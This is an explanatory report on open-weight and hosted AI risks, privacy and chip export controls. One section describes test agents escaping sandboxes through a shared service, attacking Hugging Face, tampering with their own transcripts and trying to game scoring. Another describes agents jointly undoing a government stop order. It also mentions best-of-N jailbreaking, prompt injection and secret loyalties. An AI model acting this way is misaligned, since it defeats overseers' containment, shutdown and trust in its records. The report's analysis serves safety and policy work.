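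The trial used mid-2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, without the separate safety classifiers that providers normally run. The result is therefore reasonable evidence of what novices could do with models of that generation, but Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. Open models have since overtaken that generation. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level overall with GPT-5.2, which came out four months after the trial ended. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison.

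Newer evidence is less reassuring. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity tasks. All the tasks were done on a computer, so the study does not contradict the laboratory trial, but it suggests that planning and analysis have become much easier for beginners. Nobody has published a trial of the same size with late-2026 models. Until someone does, the 2025 result neither justifies publishing a much more capable model nor shows that one would be dangerous.

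Some safeguards in biology work whichever AI a person used. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can check the sequence and the customer. Most cyberattacks involve no comparable supplier.

### The case for models people can run themselves

Supporters of open weights argue that secrecy has its own risks. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with well over 200 signatories, points out that closed models can suffer breaches or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Anyone can examine an open model. AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights, and CAISI and Epoch AI did not need Z.ai's permission to test its models. Researchers can also repeat one another's tests on exactly the same version of an open model, whereas a provider that hosts a model may change or withdraw it.

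Inspection has limits, though. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can test how such a model behaves but often can't find out why it behaves that way.

The argument that downloaded models provide continuity became more persuasive after Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) highlights how abrupt the shutdown was. A clinic or government office that had built its work on a downloaded model would have been unaffected, but it is only guaranteed continued use of the copy it already has. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered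 restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Running a model also takes work and computing resources. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 27 percent named high computing costs as a major challenge with open models.

Local models can also serve people that commercial services neglect. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on their phones without a signal. UNDP cites 2024 figures that 83 percent of people in cities used the internet, compared with 48 percent in rural areas, so a service that needs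 a constant connection leaves out many people who might gain most.

These benefits come mostly from small or specialised models, while the most serious risks come from the most capable ones. A rule that applied only to models with demonstrated dangerous abilities would not affect the cassava app or the Māori speech models. It would affect the businesses and security teams that want the strongest model they can run themselves, and Hugging Face's experience shows that they need one. The hard part is therefore deciding what to do about a small number of very capable models, most of which are Chinese.

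### What Washington considered in 2026

American policy had favoured openness for some time. In July 2024 the Commerce Department concluded that open models did not yet need to be restricted (Fortune, 2024). During 2025, Trump administration officials drew up several measures against Chinese models, including an order that would have made American hosts liable for security breaches. Colleagues who wanted to avoid regulation blocked all of them, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

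The debate returned in July 2026, after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models in several areas. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist of Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them.

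According to that account, OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals on national security grounds. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued that open models speed up innovation and strengthen cyber defence. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their competition. OpenAI's position was mixed, because it also signed the July letter in favour of open weights, while Anthropic did not. The letter defended open models in general and left room for legal action against companies that unlawfully copy closed ones. Both camps have commercial interests. Open models undercut the products that closed laboratories sell, and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model.

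The administration backed away from the restrictions and turned to making American open models more competitive. Its voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release covers only closed models (Axios, *Inside Trump's AI framework*, August 2026). The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told companies they might extend it to open weights. The framework currently leaves out the models that most need testing before release, since nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

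Since then, most proposals have aimed to build an American alternative. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer open models a national priority so that the rest of the world does not depend on Chinese ones. This could improve the models that honest businesses choose, but it would do little about attackers, who can keep using whichever published model has the fewest safeguards.

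By late November the United States had still not restricted Chinese open models or punished their makers for releasing them. On 18 November, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that the administration was considering a milder rule that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee called for better records of which models are running in the American economy, more sharing of threat information, and penalties for illicit copying. A disclosure rule would help customers and regulators see which models large companies use, but only if the companies know. A business that buys software from a supplier may not know that it contains a renamed Chinese model.

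## What risks come from keeping the most capable AI in a few data centres?

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can correct or withdraw the model, which the maker of an open-weight model cannot do. But if every developer did this, the most capable AI would run only in the data centres of a few companies. A failure there could harm people who never used the model. The companies would also gain power over everyone who depends on them and receive a great deal of private information.

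### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented failure of this kind began as a safety test. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started a round of ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which AI agents must break into software and retrieve a hidden code. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had left off the classifiers that restrain its public models to measure the agents' full ability.

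The agents could reach one shared internal service, which they needed to install software. They found ways to leave messages for one another there and to reach the internet through it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. By 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

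The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they got the codes. OpenAI's scoring program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

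Hosting did not prevent the attack, and in one respect it made the attack easier. A data centre can run thousands of copies of a very capable model at once, and these copies shared a service. METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached separately, an advantage that a single copy running at home would not have.

OpenAI was also slow to notice. In late May, during earlier training, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July the shared service broke down under the agents' activity, but the leaders who handled the breakdown did not know about the message board. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and the agents had a new board running the same day. An alert exposed the agents on 19 July, after they had turned back to OpenAI's own network and were taking over part of it. Hugging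 Face had itself already stopped the intrusion, largely with its own AI, and had announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

### What OpenAI's control of the servers made possible

Once OpenAI understood the problem, it could intervene in ways that are impossible with a downloaded model. It stopped the test runs and locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible. It also halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restarted them one by one under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

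The servers also held records of the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. These are far better evidence than a victim could collect from an attack run on a private computer, but they have limits. The agents had studied how to tamper with their own transcripts, and in about 7 percent of those METR evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its commands as different ones, though only in small ways. A little of the agents' communication was missing from the data, and METR had so much text to read that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

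OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR says it noted every removal that mattered to the conclusions. Still, outsiders learnt this much because OpenAI chose to let the investigators in, and METR worries that a harsh account could discourage companies from doing so again.

OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A similar attack could then start on hardware where nobody keeps transcripts or can restrict access to the weights. The incident is therefore a stronger argument for better containment and monitoring in data centres than for moving such models out of them.

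### Power over the people who depend on a service

A hosted model can also be dangerous to others when it does exactly what its owner wants. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar and published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that a small group controlling AI could use it to seize power. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI could do their work, the group would need far fewer people.

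Davidson and co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only one person. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, and every ministry and army that used the model would then be exposed to it. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. This third way depends directly on concentration, because sole access is impossible if several independent organisations have equally good models. Secret loyalties don't depend directly on concentration, since a downloaded model could contain one too, although outsiders can at least study its weights.

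The argument assumes AI that can replace most of the people a government relies on, which current systems can't do. The power to cut customers off is much more ordinary and already exists. In June 2026, Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for customers around the world because of an order from one government. Foreign leaders at the G7 summit reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would guarantee their countries access to advanced models, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. Such a guarantee would depend on the government that gave it keeping its word.

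### How a stop order can fail

Dependence is most serious when a government relies on a provider to carry out its own orders. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) examine a military data centre that AI agents help to run, and ask whether a civilian government could still stop a program there. Their imaginary data centre has five agents, for planning, scheduling, cyber defence, identity checks and restarting services. The government has just ordered a program to stop. The agents can undo the order in two ways:

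- The scheduling agent classes the program as critical and creates a standby copy. The order covers only copies that existed when the government issued it, so the restarting agent, which keeps critical services running, may start the new one.
- The planning agent marks the program as critical, and the cyber defence agent flags the official who gave the order as missing from an emergency roster. The flag cancels the order, and the restarting agent starts the program again.

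Every step follows a rule that looks sensible by itself, and no agent can undo the order alone. Five agents can form 31 groups (2⁵ − 1, counting single agents), and 10 of them can undo it. An inspector who tested each agent separately, beginning from the normal starting state, would find nothing wrong.

An independent view of the machines and a secure login help officials notice when a stopped program restarts and repeat the order to stop it, but the program can then restart again. Keeping it stopped also requires blocking restarts, for instance by storing the order in a register that no agent can change, although harmless programs can't restart either when the register is unreachable. Providers whose contracts reward constant availability have a reason to prefer automatic restarts.

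Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand for rules they invented and ran no experiment, so their result shows that such a failure is possible but not that it is likely. Their test for a backup is also useful outside those rules. For example, a government that rents space in a second data centre but logs in through the first provider's identity system still depends on the first provider. They also distinguish this problem from losing control of AI. A provider may have perfect control of every agent in its data centre while the elected government has no control over them.

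### Are a few companies easier to regulate?

The main reply is that concentration also makes AI governable. Large data centres and their owners are easy to identify, and a regulator can order the owners to keep records or stop a program. A regulator with 200 inspectors could assign 40 to each of five companies, but only one to every 5,000 people if a million people ran equally capable models at home.

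A case from 2025 supports this reply but also shows its limits. In August, the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, without reading the customer's data, and in September it turned off some of the unit's storage and AI services. It could do this only because the unit depended on those services. But according to the *Guardian*, the unit had already moved the recordings out of the data centre. A cut-off works best when the customer has no alternative, which is also when cutting off an innocent customer could do the most harm.

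The reply is convincing where courts and legislatures can restrain both the companies and the government. It is much weaker if the government abuses its power, because five companies are also easier to threaten than a million owners. Davidson and co-authors recommend that several independent institutions have access to the most capable models, that outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and that governments buy from more than one developer. They don't propose giving everyone the most capable models. Their recommendations would keep the number of places to inspect small without leaving one person in charge of all of them.

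### What a provider can read and keep

On an ordinary AI service, encryption protects a request on its way to the server, but the server must decrypt it before the model can process it. After that, the user's privacy depends mostly on the provider's rules and the law.

Anthropic keeps business data from its most capable models for 30 days. By default, no employee can read the conversations during that time, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, but a small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

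One of Anthropic's reasons for storing any data is to defend against *best-of-N jailbreaking*, an attack in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request. If each version has a 1 percent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. A system that deletes each request after answering it cannot link the 300 attempts.

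Outsiders can use the courts to demand data that an AI company stores. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatgPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased, because the *New York Times* was suing it over copyright. A later order required OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Business customers with a *zero data retention* agreement were unaffected, since OpenAI had never stored their requests.

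Data retention can hinder oversight. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the secret questions.

### Servers that their operator cannot read

Confidential computing replaces some of these promises with technical limits. With Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the phone checks the servers' attestation against a public list of approved programs, then encrypts the request so only servers that pass can open it. A relay run by another company forwards the request and hides the phone's internet address from Apple. The server returns an encrypted answer and deletes the request.

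According to *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026), the servers can keep the model's intermediate results encrypted between messages in a conversation, but they need keys from the user's device to read them.

Google introduced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips in a sealed environment, and a Pixel phone verifies the servers before it sends them anything. The phone uses it for work too heavy for its own chip, such as summarising recordings in more languages. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found that small timing differences could, under certain conditions, help someone identify which user sent a request. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once.

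Outside checks of such systems are still narrow. Apple lets researchers run its server software and look for flaws, but Chung and Badhe point out that this access is not itself a test result. The completed independent examination they reviewed covered how Apple sets up its servers, but not how the AI service behaves.

Attackers can also defeat the hardware's protections. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept data moving between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors that support confidential computing, and could then forge the proof that a server was running approved software. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which most criminals don't have but a data centre's operator does. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a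 curious employee or a remote hacker, but less well against an operator determined to cheat.

### Looking for misuse without reading the content

If a provider can't read requests, abuse monitoring that depends on reading them stops working. The provider can still limit how many requests an account sends, but it can't tell a chemistry student from someone planning a poisoning. To restore this monitoring, it has to put the checks inside the protected system and decide what information may leave it.

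The strictest choice is to let no information out of the system. A classifier inside it can refuse a harmful request, but nobody learns who sent the request, and the sender can keep rewording it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a less strict approach called Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across a business customer's requests. The content stays on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's under keys that only the customer controls. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity.

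If there were eight categories and four levels of severity, each alert would have one of 32 possible values, far less information than the text of a conversation. This design avoids a weakness of Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which send warnings to the customer even if the customer is the wrongdoer. But OpenAI has to decide whether to act against an account without seeing the account's activity. When misuse is rare, most alerts are false alarms, so innocent customers may have to show OpenAI their private data to clear themselves.

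By late August 2026, neither company had published an independent audit or explained how its software reads content that the company says it can't see. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a rule against employees reading the data from systems being unable to read it. Software has to unlock the content to scan it, and whoever writes that software decides what it looks for. OpenAI's promise has one exception. It keeps images that its systems flag as apparent child sexual abuse, and its staff review them, because American law requires the company to report such images.

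### Apple's abandoned photo scan

Apple tried to solve the same problem on the phone itself. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would check photos before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would compare a digital fingerprint of each photo with a list of fingerprints from known child abuse images. Cryptography would keep the result secret from the phone's owner, and Apple could open the matches only after an account had about 30. Apple's staff would then check the images and report real cases.

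The 30-match threshold protected people from chance errors. If one innocent photo in a million matched by accident, someone with 100,000 photos would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one false match, but practically no chance of 30. This calculation assumes that false matches happen independently, so it doesn't cover deliberate ones. Within two weeks, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting program from Apple's software and produced unrelated images with the same fingerprint. An attacker could in principle have sent someone a whole set of such images, although Apple planned a second fingerprint check on its servers to catch such cases.

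The more lasting objection was that a phone able to look for one kind of forbidden image can look for others, and its owner cannot tell from the list of fingerprints which images they represent. Apple promised to refuse any government that asked it to add other images, and to use only fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries. Critics doubted that it could keep refusing a government that controlled access to a large market. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. It later argued that scanning everyone's private photos would create new weaknesses for data thieves to exploit and could lead to much broader surveillance.

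The same objection applies to a classifier inside a protected server, because an outsider would find it very hard to work out from its weights everything it flags.

### Why local processing does not guarantee privacy

Apple's plan would have examined photos on the owner's phone and still reported some of them to Apple, so knowing where the computation happens is not enough. Chung and Badhe, who both work at Google, argue that people also need to know what data an assistant collects, stores and can send, and what changes with each update.

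An AI assistant can mishandle private information even when its model runs entirely on a laptop. For example, an assistant that prepares someone for a meeting may combine a calendar entry with private emails and infer that a colleague is on medical leave, which nobody wrote in the meeting notes. From a single note, it may create a summary, a search index, an inferred fact and several log entries, which may remain after the note is deleted. Prompt injection in a meeting agenda could also make it email a confidential comment to a stranger.

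Chung and Badhe then rated the public documentation of four systems from 0 to 3 on five aspects of privacy. Private Cloud Compute runs on servers, while Apple's programming interface for its on-device models, Android's interface for Gemini Nano, and Microsoft Recall run locally. Wherever the documentation was detailed enough to score, the server system scored at least as high as each local one. It scored 2 on retention, while Apple's on-device interface scored 1, because Apple specifies that the servers keep nothing from a single request but gives less detail about deleting the transcript of a local session. Documentation of tool use and outside connections was too thin to score for any of the four. The ratings measure documentation rather than actual protection, and Chung and Badhe warn against using them to rank products.

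Microsoft's Recall feature shows most clearly that keeping data on a device doesn't always keep it private. Recall takes frequent screenshots of a Windows computer and stores and analyses them there, so that the owner can search for anything that has appeared on the screen. Microsoft's servers don't receive the screenshots, but an abusive partner who knows the PIN may be able to search them, and a court may be able to order a journalist to unlock them. After security researchers criticised the first version in 2024, Microsoft made the feature optional and strengthened its encryption and access controls. These changes protect the screenshots from thieves and malicious software much better than before, but not from someone who can make the owner log in.

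## Do chip export controls reach AI that runs on devices?

A government that cannot recall a downloaded model may still be able to limit access to the chips that run it. Chips are easier to control than model weights because nobody can copy them, and only a few companies make the fastest ones. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. These controls cover most data-centre AI chips and a few of the fastest graphics cards for home computers. They leave out phones, ordinary laptops and most computers inside cars and robots, so they hinder training a large model far more than running one.

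### How the rules measure a chip

The current tests date from October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, revised its first set of rules. The main measure is *total processing performance* (TPP):

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation*

Multiplying by the number of bits puts chips that calculate at different precisions on one scale. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 8,000, and so does one that performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations. If a chip supports several precisions, the highest score counts.

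This measure alone would be easy to get around. A company could divide a fast chip into several small ones that each stay below the limit, then connect them in a server. The rules therefore also use *performance density*, the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Small chips made this way have the same density as the large one. The last test is whether the maker designs or markets the chip for data centres.

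| Type of chip | TPP | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 4,800 or more | Any | Upper tier of controls |
| For data centres | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Upper tier of controls |
| For data centres | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Lower tier of controls |
| For data centres | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Lower tier of controls |
| For other uses | Below 4,800 | Any | Outside these controls |

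The main rules of 2026 changed who needs a licence and how officials review applications, but set no new values for these tests. A chip that the controls don't cover is still subject to other restrictions, such as those on sales to certain military users.

### A robot's computer and a data-centre chip

Nvidia advertises its Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, as capable of 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations a second, but this assumes that the chip can skip many of the zeros in a model's weights. The export rules count the speed without that shortcut, which is half the advertised figure.

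| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor, for robots | 1,035 | 4 | 4,140 |
| RTX 5090 D, a gaming card for China | 1,188 | 4 | 4,750 |
| RTX 5090, a gaming card | 1,676 | 4 | 6,704 |
| H200, for data centres | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |

Jetson Thor scores 4,140, which is 14 percent below the limit of 4,800, and it is not a data-centre product, so these controls do not apply to it. If Nvidia sold the same chip for data centres, it would fall into the upper tier unless its area exceeded about 700 square millimetres (4,140 ÷ 5.92), and few chips are that large. The RTX 5090, which can run a 27-billion-parameter model at home, is over the 4,800 limit. Nvidia designed the version for China to score 1 percent below that limit.

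A chip below the limit can still run a capable model. Jetson Thor has 128 GB of memory, enough for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. That model uses about 5 billion parameters per token, or 2.5 GB at 4 bits. Jetson Thor can read 273 GB per second, so in theory it could generate up to 109 tokens a second. An H200 reads its memory almost 18 times as fast and can serve many people each time it reads the model's parameters, so the practical difference between the two is mostly how many people they can serve.

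### Selling chips to China

Until January 2026, officials reviewed applications to sell these chips to China under a *presumption of denial*, meaning they would normally refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 meets both conditions, but Nvidia's B200, from the next generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, which is over the limit.

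The exporter also can't send China more than half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer has to screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.

In July, a Commerce Department official told Congress that very few Nvidia H200 chips had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). China was also restricting imports. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

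On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). At a round price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips.

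### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company can use a chip without owning it. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's government was checking the story. American rules already required a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign branches, as the Commerce Department confirmed in guidance that the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) analysed in June. But renting time on someone else's chips abroad was generally legal.

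The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Since 19 November 2026, it has required a licence above a certain size. It exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

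The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total TPP of 12 million, or about 758 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832). Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work across linked sites.

Legally, the rule still governs chips, not cloud services. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre with large Chinese customers. If a data centre takes on such customers later, the change of use itself requires a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion to China high. American-owned companies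 there are exempt if the exporter files reports.

The rule depends heavily on data centre operators knowing who their customers are. A Chinese company could rent 500 H200s from each of three unconnected operators and stay below the threshold at all of them. Each operator would be obeying the rule and would have no reason to compare customer lists with the others.

### Checking where a chip is

Most of these rules rely on paperwork, so in May 2025 some members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill proposing that exported AI chips be able to confirm their location. Nvidia developed optional software for this the same year.

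One method of checking a chip's location uses the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. A round trip to a machine 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 10 milliseconds, so a faster reply shows that the chip is closer. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make a distant chip seem close.

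Checking a chip's location remotely works well for a data centre with a permanent connection. A robot or laptop may be offline for good reasons, so we can infer little when it doesn't respond. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it remotely.

### The control on model weights

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes. The rule applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and exempted published weights. Companies were to comply from 15 May, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights, which had never taken effect in practice.

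Even if the government had enforced the control, it would not have affected the models that people run at home, because American export rules generally don't cover software and technology that anyone can obtain freely. It would mainly have affected where companies such as OpenAI could store their closed models. The government can still restrict a particular model, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5, but such an order works only if a provider can carry it out.

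### Training, serving and running one copy

People often ask whether chip controls "work" without specifying what they should prevent. The November threshold makes it possible to compare different uses. Suppose a Chinese company rents 758 H200s and trains a model at 16-bit precision, using 40 percent of the chips' rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second:

*operations per day = 758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10²²*

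Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At this rate, training it would take five months. OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, by a much rougher estimate, and training it would take seven years. The threshold therefore allows training a model on the scale of early 2025 but makes training a current one impractical.

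Serving a model to the public also takes many chips. Suppose eight H200s can answer 100 people at once, and a service has 10 million users, 1 percent of whom are active at any moment. The service would need 8,000 chips, more than ten times the threshold.

| Use | H200s needed in these examples | What American controls can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model like GPT-5 in 90 days | About 21,000 | Make it slow and expensive |
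| Serving 10 million users | 8,000 | Limit the number of users, or force a switch to other chips |
| Running one copy of an open model with a trillion parameters | 8 | Very little, since a customer can rent this many without a licence |
| Running a small model on a phone or robot | None | Nothing |

The third row may matter most for misuse. Someone who wants to attack a bank needs one copy of a good model for a few days. Epoch AI's Firefox attacks with GLM-5.3 cost about $1,000 each. Chip controls can delay when a Chinese laboratory can train such a model, but they have little effect once the laboratory publishes the weights.

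### Does scarcity keep large-scale AI where people can watch it?

Supporters of chip controls argue that scarce chips keep the most powerful AI in a few large, visible buildings. Figures on where chips go partly support this. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* explains that the estimate comes from customs records and that China's share includes the chips it makes itself.

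The building is also easy to find. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres, and researchers outside China have estimated its size from satellite images, its cooling equipment and company statements. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, it uses 170 megawatts and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip with the same rated speed as the H200. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales to China would have added about as much computing power as the Horinger site has in one quarter.

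The controls make Horinger less energy-efficient. It uses 2.1 kilowatts for every H100's worth of computing, while a server full of real H100s needs about 1.3 per chip. China has plenty of electricity, so it can tolerate this. Its harder problem is making enough chips, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte. Multiplied together, these figures put Huawei's computing output at about 1 percent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar view and warned that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make until at least 2028. Actual sales seem to have been a small fraction of that.

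A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but not what it is running. An American agency can demand records from a data centre in Tennessee, but only the Chinese government can demand them from one in Horinger, China. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. If that continues, a growing share of Chinese AI will run on chips that American rules cannot reach.

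Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Chinese trade figures for the 15 months to June 2025 show $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, at prices typical of AI servers, while Malaysia's figures show exports to China of only $0.6 billion. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describes the gap as consistent with smuggling but not proof of it. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify three likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including direct purchase by universities and research institutes. Smugglers have good reason to hide where these chips end up, so some of the scarcest chips may be among the hardest to monitor.

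On balance, chip scarcity keeps the largest AI projects in places that governments can identify. Whether anyone can inspect or stop those projects depends on which government has authority over the site.

### Does scarcity produce models that run anywhere?

Critics argue instead that a chip shortage forces Chinese developers to build efficient models and give them away, which spreads AI to places where nobody can monitor it. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that a Chinese company built under export restrictions and that rivalled leading closed models at a fraction of the cost. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, a small gap for an industry with so much less computing power.

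Scarcity has made Chinese companies more efficient, but SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, gives examples that mostly help large services. These include processing many users' requests in large batches and dividing the stages of each answer between different groups of chips, neither of which helps a phone with one user. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 330 GB of memory at 4 bits per weight, so it requires a server or a very unusual home computer.

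It is also unclear whether chip scarcity explains why the models are open. Meta had plenty of chips when it published its Llama models in 2023, and Google and OpenAI have released open-weight models too. But a company with few chips has an extra reason to publish, because other people's hardware can then run its model. Stewart reports that six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Attracting users abroad without paying for servers may therefore be especially valuable to them. Even without export controls, though, competition and the cost of computing would push developers towards efficiency.

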